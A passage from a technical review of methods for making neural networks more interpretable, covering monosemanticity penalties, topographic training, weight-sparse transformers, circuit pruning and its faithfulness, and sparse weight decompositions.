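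L1 does not discourage a neuron from representing several features. If two features never occur together, the total activation is the same whether they share a neuron or have one each. Training can also reduce the penalty by rescaling a neuron's parameters. In a ReLU network, halving a neuron's bias and incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the neuron's contribution to R.

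In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, a well-chosen L1 penalty produced mostly monosemantic neurons with little loss of performance. There is little evidence from language models. *Training for Interpretability*, a blog post about a 30-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, reports that L1 raised perplexity from about 20 to about 23 and lowered a polysemanticity score by only 5 percent. The remaining activations were weaker but hardly more specialised. The experiment was small and informal, so its results need to be confirmed.

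### Overlap between directions

Because the feature directions are unknown during training, a penalty on overlap has to use something else in their place. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, used tokens. They trained one-layer transformers to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the penalty

(1/T) Σ √(Pᵢ/E), where Pᵢ = Σ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)² over all j ≠ i.

Here hᵢ is the vector for token i, ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length one, T is the number of tokens and E is the number of dimensions. The penalty acts on the output of an extra layer, VMASK, which learns to pick out important tokens. Another term encourages overlap between tokens that attention links strongly, so the model can still represent their interactions.

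To measure readability, Chang and colleagues calculated each token's capacity, using the formula of Scherlis and colleagues with tokens in place of features. They then deleted the 30 percent of tokens with the highest capacity and recorded how far accuracy fell, in percentage points:

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | Fall after deletion | IMDB accuracy | Fall after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.2% | 4.0 | 80.1% | 3.5 |
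| With VMASK | 72.6% | 8.1 | 78.4% | 4.9 |
| With VMASK and both penalties | 73.0% | 17.2 | 78.5% | 28.5 |

The penalties themselves barely affected accuracy, since the 1.7-point drop on IMDB came with the extra layer. But much larger penalty weights reduced accuracy on SST-2 to 63 percent.

The larger drops show that capacity became a better guide to which words matter, but not that features overlap less. The penalty compares tokens within one text, and tokens such as "great" and "superb" share a feature, so their vectors ought to overlap. The test also doesn't measure whether any neuron has a single meaning.

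Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, compared whole inputs instead. They fine-tuned Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. To this they added the penalty

‖zzᵀ − I‖²,

with a weight of 0.0001. Each entry of zzᵀ is the cosine similarity between the activations for two inputs, and I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is zero when all inputs have perpendicular activations.

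GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' outputs met the criteria for three datasets. For the base version of Llama 2, the share that passed rose from 44 to 56 percent on toxicity, from 46 to 53 percent on rewriting negative thoughts, and from 11 to 22 percent on sycophancy. Llama 3 gained an average of 3.8 points. An L1 penalty did worse than decorrelation in eight of nine comparisons.

Decorrelation, which Yan and colleagues use as a proxy for monosemanticity, matches it only under narrow conditions. If every input contained exactly one feature, comparing inputs would mean comparing feature directions. But real texts contain many features, and two French texts should have the French direction in common. Rotating the neuron axes also leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the penalty is the same for monosemantic neurons as for rotated mixtures of them. The gains more likely come from slower overfitting to small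 preference datasets, which is also how Yan and colleagues explain them.

The blog post tested a related penalty on correlations between neurons. The penalty cut the correlations by about 40 percent, but the polysemanticity score rose by about 15 percent. That would fit the 45° example, though the result needs a larger and more careful test.

### Similarity among the inputs that activate a unit

A more direct approach is to reward a unit for responding to similar inputs. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, did this for images. Let aₙ be a unit's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between images n and m according to a separate, frozen image model. The unit's score is

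Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, with both sums over all pairs of images.

A pair counts heavily only if the unit is strongly active on both images. The penalty is 1 minus the average score of the active units.

Comparing every pair of images takes too long during training, but one pass through them is enough to compute the numerator. If hₙ is the frozen model's vector for image n, scaled to length one, then ‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² equals Σ aₙ² plus twice the numerator. For 65,536 images, this reduced the time from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

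Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues mainly trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three image models, so most of their results concern a reading tool, with the underlying model left as it was. They also measured purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders, with purity and explained variance both measured on ImageNet:

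| Image model | Purity without penalty | With penalty | Variance explained without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Purity rose in all 12 combinations of image model and autoencoder type, though it stayed below 0.08 for standard ReLU autoencoders. The penalty doesn't use class labels, so purity is a partly independent check. However, it covers only active units, and a unit that detects only fur still has low purity.

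They then fine-tuned two image classifiers with the penalty. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.3 to 80.9 percent for ResNet-50 and from 78.45 to 78.52 percent for a CLIP model. The ResNet gain appeared only at the largest of four penalty weights, and the other three gave slightly lower accuracy than no penalty. These results suggest that the penalty does little harm to accuracy, but they are weak evidence that it helps.

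### Neighbouring neurons

Topographic training assigns each unit a position on a two-dimensional grid and penalises differences between the weights of neighbours. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) applied this penalty to the attention layers of a 12-layer vision transformer with 384 units per layer. They trained three models at each of three penalty weights α on about 127,000 images from 100 classes.

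For each of 20 classes, they found the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied those units' activations from an image of the class into the network's processing of another image and measured how much the class score changed. They divided this change by the change from copying 16 random units to get the patching ratio. They also scored each unit's selectivity by the entropy of its activity across classes, with 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all.

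| α | Accuracy | Patching ratio | Average selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 2.79 | 0.236 |

The units most active for a class became more influential, but the average unit was no more selective. Selectivity depends only on when a unit is active, whereas the patching ratio also depends on how later layers use that unit. If later layers give more weight to a class's 16 most active units, the ratio rises even if their activations stay the same.

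This experiment directly tested one of the four quantities that training might change, the share of neurons with one clear meaning. It used class selectivity as a proxy and found no improvement. The patching ratio is closest to circuit size, since it indicates whether a few units have much of the effect, but nobody searched for the smallest sufficient circuit. Circuits may therefore become easier to read without any change in individual neurons. Ranka and colleagues conclude that tests of single neurons can miss real gains. Their selectivity score could also miss neurons that specialise in textures or parts of objects, which many classes share.

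The experiment provides little evidence about the other two quantities, features per dimension and overlap between directions. A sparse autoencoder needed 11 percent fewer active features per token at α = 1, but this count estimates how many features are active at once, and differences in accuracy accounted for 72 percent of its variation across the nine models. The reported averages, 1,274 and 1,134, also can't come from the autoencoder the paper describes, which allows only 32 active features.

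Even the rise in the patching ratio is uncertain, because the test behind its very small p-value treats 60 combinations of class and training run as independent. A test on the averages of the three runs gives p = 0.08. The 16 units were only 6 percent closer together on the grid at α = 1, and the ratio had already risen at α = 0.1, where they were not statistically significantly closer. So the extra influence may not come from spatial clustering at all.

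### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Some researchers add terms with the opposite aim. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, noticed that switching off neurons specific to French harmed large language models less than small ones. They proposed that losing monosemantic neurons is part of the reason why larger models perform better, and that training could speed up the process. They score a neuron's activation z by

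(z − z̄)² / S²,

where z̄ and S² are the neuron's mean and variance on earlier inputs.

This score measures how unusual an activation is, not whether the neuron has a single meaning. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its score when active is (1 − p)/p. The score is therefore 49 for a neuron that responds to one feature found in 2 percent of inputs, and also for a neuron that responds to two unrelated features, each found in a different 1 percent of inputs.

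Trying to suppress a high-scoring neuron can raise its score. The obvious method is to add a constant that brings the neuron's activation to its mean before it reaches the next layer. If the original activation was useful, the gradient pushes the corrected value back up, which also moves the original activation even further from its mean. In tests on an image model, this method made the targeted neurons score higher. *Learning from Emergence* avoids the problem by reversing the sign of the gradient. This raised the average score of BERT, a language model, on a set of language tests from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 with tuned settings, compared with 79.8 for the obvious method. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by at most 0.3 points, even with tuning.

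Wang, Di and colleagues turned the idea into a penalty called L2E in *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025). The penalty adds log (z − z̄)² to the loss for the highest-scoring 2 percent of units. They applied it to two middle layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, training the models for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

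These gains do not establish that polysemantic neurons help. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave the same average gain as L2E for the 410-million-parameter model when the prompt contained no examples. On ARC-Challenge, one of the tests, every model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. L2E also acts on the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which form the residual stream, where individual coordinates need not have a meaning.

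A cleaner experiment comes from image classification. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used one penalty in both directions. Their class selectivity index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. They trained 20 networks at each setting. In an 18-layer network, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent, and reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy about where it started. Even slight pressure towards more selectivity lowered accuracy, and the strongest pressure cut it to about 25 percent.

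When the penalty starts may also matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that networks did worse when a strong penalty on selectivity was applied from the start of training than when it began after five passes through the data. Selective neurons may help a network learn even if the finished network doesn't need them.

### Robustness to noise and scarce data

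The strongest evidence that monosemantic features help performance comes from experiments with noisy or scarce data. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained image models without labels and then fitted a linear classifier to their outputs. In one version they did not allow negative outputs, a constraint with a similar purpose to a penalty. In another they passed the outputs through a sparse autoencoder. On ImageNet-100, their measure of monosemanticity, which is essentially purity, was 1 percent for the ordinary model, 12 percent with non-negative outputs and 7 percent with the autoencoder. A unit equally active for all 100 classes would score 1 percent, and even the improved units were far from responding to a single class.

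| Share of wrong training labels | Ordinary outputs | Non-negative outputs | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 66.1% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 63.8% | 60.7% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 48.1% | 45.7% |

On the smaller images of CIFAR-100, networks with non-negative outputs were 1.8 points less accurate when all labels were correct. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on 10 percent of the ImageNet-100 images, the non-negative version was less accurate on the training images (84 percent vs. 89) but more accurate on new ones (53 percent vs. 49), so it seems to have memorised less.

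They also fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on a sentiment task using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Ordinary LoRA raised the average score for harmful responses from 4.8 to 7.9, while a sparse version lowered it to 3.5. With a dataset of general instructions, the two versions barely differed.

A toy model with 40 features in 20 dimensions suggests why the effect depends on noise. Overlap lets a network keep more information, but it also gives a classifier more ways to fit noise. With correct labels, a network with overlapping features reached 58 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for one that kept 20 features separate and dropped the rest. When 90 percent of the labels were wrong, the network with overlapping features did worse, at 26 percent compared with 31 percent.

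### Whether the results conflict

The studies measure different things, as the table shows:

| Source | What counts as monosemantic | Models | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Emergence* | Unusually large or small activations | BERT; image models up to 88 million parameters | Suppressing it: average gains of up to 0.9 points |
| *Learning Towards Emergence* | The same | Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters | Suppressing it: gains of 0.5 to 1.8 points |
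| Leavitt and Morcos | A stronger average response to one class | Small image classifiers | Suppressing it: gains of up to 2 points; encouraging it: losses |
| Zhang and colleagues | Activating images that share a class | Mainly an 18-layer image model | Encouraging it: −1.8 to 0 points on clean labels, up to 13.6 with wrong labels |
| Yan and colleagues | Dissimilar activations for different inputs | Llama, 7 and 8 billion parameters | Encouraging it: gains of up to 13 points |

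Most of these findings are compatible. Suppressing rare, extreme activations may help slightly on ordinary tests, while sparse features help when labels are unreliable. Several of the methods may also work simply because they reduce overfitting, regardless of how they affect what neurons represent.

The results that come closest to conflicting are from image classifiers. Leavitt and Morcos found that more class selectivity hurt accuracy on clean data, but the experiments with MonoLoss and non-negative outputs showed little or no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. One reason could be that class selectivity is too strict a goal. A neuron for fur has a single meaning but responds to many classes, and forcing it to respond to only one would remove a feature that all of them use. The choice of layers to penalize probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results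 when they penalized only the last three.

Nobody has settled whether monosemantic neurons help or harm a large language model. Settling it would require applying the same penalty during full training runs, with a positive sign in some and a negative sign in others, and separately measuring what the neurons represent.

### Lowering the penalty without the intended change

A network can satisfy any of these penalties without becoming more readable. For example, when Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with MonoLoss applied directly to its existing last layer, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They avoided this by applying the penalty to an added linear layer instead. One unit in the new layer was active on 73 images, compared with 2,837 for the unit of the same rank in an unpenalised model. But clear units in an added layer don't show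 that the layers below it are easier to read.

With the strongest penalty, nearly 40 percent of the autoencoder units trained on one image model had a score of zero. The penalty averages only over units that are active in the current batch, so switching off an unclear unit lowers the penalty as effectively as making the unit clearer. The main experiments used weaker penalties, but a penalty of any strength creates the same incentive.

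Leavitt and Morcos checked whether their networks had kept class selectivity by rotating it into combinations of units, where the penalty would not measure it. They searched each layer for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty had therefore removed most of the selectivity it targeted, rather than just moving it.

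Researchers who add a penalty to encourage readability need to do a similar search in the places the penalty doesn't cover, including weak activations, which a later LayerNorm can restore to full size. They can't use a score that is part of the loss as the test, because training has optimised the network to do well on it.

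## Setting most weights to zero

New activation functions and penalties mostly change when neurons are active, and leave nearly every neuron connected to every coordinate of the residual stream. In the sparse-activation model of Korznikov and colleagues, at most 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active on any token, but each neuron has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights. Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, a researcher would still have to work out which neurons affect which. Training a network with most of its weights at zero leaves fewer connections to check.

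### Interference weights

Suppose an early layer adds feature i to the residual stream along a direction wᵢ, and a later layer detects feature j by projecting the stream onto a direction rⱼ. The strength of the connection from i to j is

rⱼ · wᵢ.

Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the network doesn't store it as a single number. With 10,000 features there are 100 million virtual weights, and a narrow residual stream can't set them all independently. If the stream has 1,000 dimensions, the table of virtual weights has a rank of at most 1,000. But the simplest useful table passes each feature on unchanged. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 10,000. The argument behind the Welch bound applies here too, so if the diagonal entries are 1, the off-diagonal entries must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.03.

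Unrelated features therefore end up connected, and knowing every feature direction exactly doesn't remove these connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them interference weights. In their toy models, two networks trained from different random seeds matched in their useful weights but not in their interference weights. They also built examples where useful and interference weights overlap in size, so ignoring small weights doesn't separate the two. They describe the work as preliminary, but suspect that interference weights are the main obstacle to explaining a whole model instead of one prompt at a time.

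Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear examples of interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so it does little damage. The connection runs from an input token to an output token, so it can't be a by-product of badly estimated features.

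Removing such connections after training was only a partial solution. Turner and colleagues wrote the model out as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, then deleted those with the least effect on the output. Deleting 70 percent raised the loss by 0.01, and deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, so the researchers doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would make the description of the model much shorter, though they think a different choice of units might.

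If most weights are exactly zero, a researcher can see directly which connections exist. The blog post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the method's big advantage as a guarantee that, if researchers treat the neurons and residual coordinates as the features, the connections between them will be sparse and free of interference weights. The zeros also give the residual stream the privileged axes it normally lacks, since rotating the stream would make most of the zeros nonzero. However, the advantage depends on features lining up with neurons and coordinates. If one coordinate carries two unrelated features, every connection to it involves both.

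### How the training works

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by larger models. Most had 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates. The limit on nonzero values covers biases and token embeddings as well as weights. Each training step has two parts:

1. The optimiser, a version of Adam, updates every weight, including those at zero.
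2. In each matrix, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction in every matrix, but leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons die.

A deleted weight can return if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise survive. Training therefore determines the positions of the connections, whereas Jermyn and colleagues fixed them at random in advance.

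All weights are allowed to be nonzero when training begins. The procedure then steadily reduces the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual reduction helped substantially, although some much faster schedules reached a similar final loss.

The model's activations are also mildly sparse. Wherever a layer reads, computes or writes, the model keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity gave a better combination of loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. The model also uses a version of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the average, so zeros stay zero. A dense table scores every possible next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

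Because the procedure fixes the number of nonzero weights, the researchers could widen a model without adding more of them. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of possible connections and halves the average number of actual connections per neuron. The wider model can represent more functions with the same number of nonzero weights, because the positions of those weights also carry information.

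### Finding the circuits

In each of the 20 test tasks, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In others, it must close a nested list with the right number of brackets, or track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave each node its own switch, which either leaves the node on or holds it at its average activation. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a residual coordinate that a particular layer reads or writes. With the model's weights fixed, an optimiser then adjusts the switches to minimise

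task loss + c × (number of nodes left on),

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A switch has no useful gradient of its own, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The usual target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.86. For each model and task, the researchers ran this search 256 times to find good settings.

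This search produced the sixteenfold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models. Switching off only the nodes in a sparse model's circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so these nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

Among the sparse models, allowing fewer nonzero weights at the same width made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

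### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for choosing the closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

- The first feedforward layer writes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the signal that marks any quotation mark as its key, which determines how much attention a position receives. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark.
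- The head copies the other signal to the end of the string. If the number is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. In an ordinary model, each would have thousands. The account simplifies the circuit by treating the head's query, which determines what the head looks for, as constant. To check this, the researchers replaced the query with a constant across all the training text. This raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did.

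The circuit for nested lists detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding tokens, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. A long list should therefore dilute the signal until the model mistakes a nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also cause the opposite mistake. These tests are stronger evidence than finding a small circuit, because they show that the explanation predicts the whole model's behavior on new inputs.

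Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits by hand because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They only partly explain how the model tracks a variable's type. In the nested-list circuit, the six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and supporting parts have another 1,217. The researchers think it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. In more complex tasks, one concept often spreads over several nodes that also do other things. Large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

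### Why sparse models are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. The H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion in its other units. Only the slower units can skip zeros scattered through a matrix, and the researchers found that using them for this was worthwhile only when fewer than about 1 percent of weights were nonzero.

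The chips do have a faster mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four entries, but it can at most double the speed. Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not close the gap completely, because connecting any stored weight to any arithmetic unit takes more space than the regular grid that a dense multiplication needs.

Faster sparse multiplication would not remove every inefficiency in training. To decide which connections to keep, the optimiser needs a gradient for every possible connection, and computing these gradients means multiplying two dense matrices. Adam also stores two running averages for each weight, even if the weight is zero. When Gao and colleagues tried discarding most of these averages, training went worse. Many neurons also stopped activating during training, which wasted more computation. The researchers think these problems can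 be solved, but did not solve them.

They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Part of the difficulty may be that the models are too narrow, since their layers have thousands of units while large sparse autoencoders have millions. Alternatively, some sharing among small groups of nodes may always help performance, in which case a wider model trained on the same loss would still have some polysemantic nodes.

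### Bridges to dense models

Because weight-sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the abilities of the best dense models, so they tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention and feedforward layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

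Besides the usual next-token loss, training has two goals. One is for each encoder and decoder to predict the other model's activations accurately. The other is for mixtures of the two models to work. For example, the dense model processes a text up to some layer, an encoder converts the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. Training adjusts the sparse model so that this mixture gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the dense model alone. Training also uses mixtures that start with the sparse model. L layers allow 2ᴸ mixtures, so the researchers used only those that switch models once.

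A bridge lets researchers change one readable node in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. In a test on two four-layer models, the researchers switched a node that represents the kind of quotation mark from "double" to "single". When they applied the corresponding change to the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

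These results show that the directions found with the bridges affect the dense model's output in the expected way. They don't establish that the dense model computes the feature with the same circuit, because a different computation could produce a matching direction. The researchers picked both nodes by hand and call the results preliminary. They suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of texts that matter for safety, such as examples of deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

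### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuits

A circuit can solve a task without being the one the full model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In this test, researchers replace the activation of each supposedly irrelevant node with its activation on some other text, instead of its average, and swap activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, neither change should hurt performance.

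Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori (2026), which found that small, readable circuits from weight-sparse models can misrepresent what the models compute. Drori trained models on simple English stories and tested them on two tasks that involved choosing the right pronoun and one that involved choosing between a question mark and a full stop. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

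Drori then gave the pruning procedure a task that no model would have learned. After a phrase about a man, the right continuation was "is", and after one about a woman, it was "when". Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task. This is possible partly because there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, and switching off the others can remove contributions that normally cancel these continuations.

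Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node indicated the gender of the first person in the sentence, but in the full model its activation at the final word didn't depend on that person. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the words, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every example used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking up the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second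 person. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points. In many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, the circuit gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences.

Normalization can also make a circuit look better than it is. Switching off most nodes makes the activations smaller, and the final normalization layer then scales them up, which can turn a slight push towards the right answer into a confident prediction. When Drori held the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so this did not fully fix the problem.

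Drori concludes that the pruning procedure is flawed and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The zeros in a sparse model don't depend on what pruning finds, so a researcher still has far fewer connections to check. The failed predictions on long lists also remain good evidence, because Gao and colleagues tested them on the full model.

The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is harder to interpret. The same procedure produced both sets of circuits, so a bias that shrinks all circuits equally can't explain it. But the difference may reflect how easily one can cut a small working network out of each model, rather than the size of the mechanism the model itself uses. The failures may also have been less common in the original study, where Gao and colleagues switched nodes off by setting them to their averages. Drori set them to zero because this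 usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided both the pruning and the choice of tasks. They asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters, across the whole range of training text. For each nonzero weight in their sample, they did the following:

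1. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most.
2. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function. One rule, for example, was true when the current word was "import" or "from".
3. They tested each rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule was true, and then only where it was false.

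In one example, setting a weight to zero raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring the weight only where the rule is true removes 90 percent of that rise, the rule has a recovery of 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule is false removes 10 percent, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and was true at no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a rule that was true almost everywhere could get a high score by accident when a weight had almost no effect.

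The researchers then tested the best rule for each weight on text that had played no part in writing or choosing it. The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its average score on ten further samples was reliably high enough:

| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | On new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model of Gao and colleagues | 37% | 35% | 15% |
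| Drori's sparse story model | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The Python model may have an advantage, since code is full of fixed keywords that a simple rule can pick out. In Drori's sparse model, about 2 percent of the weights are nonzero, or 200 of every 10,000. About 19 of those 200 have a robust rule and 181 don't. In the dense model, about 150 of every 10,000 weights have a robust rule and 9,850 don't. The sparse model is easier to read mostly because it has fewer weights to explain.

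Individual weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which makes their scores noisier and the test harder to pass. But sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

The test covers when a weight matters, but not what it contributes then. The rules use only nearby tokens, so they can't describe a weight that depends on the meaning of a passage or on whether the text is inside an open string, and the rates may therefore be too low. Even so, only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had robust rules.

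One neuron in the Python model is active mostly on numbers. A reader who looked only at its activations would call it a digit detector and miss the separate contributions of its nine nonzero incoming weights. The rules for these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases.

### Cheaper ways to get sparse connections

Researchers have since looked for ways to get sparse connections without training a sparse model from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary trained model and approximates each weight matrix W as a product AB, where both A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the outputs of W on a small sample of text, with a fixed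 limit on the number of nonzero entries.

They replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way. The errors added up across layers and left the loss at 3.90, but adjusting the values of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with Gao and colleagues' method, with about as many nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, while training the sparse model used 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were roughly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, switching off the sparse model's circuit barely hurt its performance, while the decomposed model's circuits were necessary.

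The saving is smaller than the difference in token counts, because the decomposition starts from a model that OpenAI had already trained. The comparison also used much less sparsity, with about 1 weight in 3 nonzero instead of 1 in 1,000, so it doesn't show that the decomposition can match the most readable sparse models. The units still read from and write to GPT-2's residual stream, whose coordinates need not have any meaning. Yan, Huang and colleagues caution against assuming that each unit is monosemantic.

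Their way of finding circuits is less prone to the failures Drori found. They ranked units by estimated effect on the task and kept the top ones, which gives only one candidate circuit of each size. They then tested these circuits on prompts they had not used for the ranking, but a circuit could pass this test and still fail on a different kind of prompt.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made the connections between tokens sparse rather than the weights. They fine-tuned ordinary models so that attention heads passed information between as few pairs of tokens as possible. Each pair of tokens has a switch that turns its connection on or off, and training minimises the expected number of switches that are on while holding the loss close to a chosen target. When the loss is below the target, training automatically puts more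 emphasis on turning switches off.

In OLMo-7B, 0.44 percent of these connections remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. But the weights stay dense, so the method simplifies how information moves between tokens without separating the features inside each layer.

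| Method | What it makes sparse | Share left | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | All weights, from the start of training | As little as 0.1% | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Yan, Huang and colleagues | Two factors of each weight matrix, after training | About 32% | All layers of GPT-2 Small; single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters |
| Draye and colleagues | Attention between tokens, after training | 0.2 to 0.4% | Up to 7 billion parameters |

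Neither of the methods that need less compute has produced a large model in which each neuron has only a few connections. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains sparse models from scratch, but they are small, and its main comparison uses models in which only 75 percent of the weights are zero.

Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, a design that splits a layer into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Such a model could have more nonzero weights in total without using all of them for any one token. They expect this to make sparse models more efficient and think it might also reduce the pressure to share neurons between features.

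## Many small experts, few used at a time

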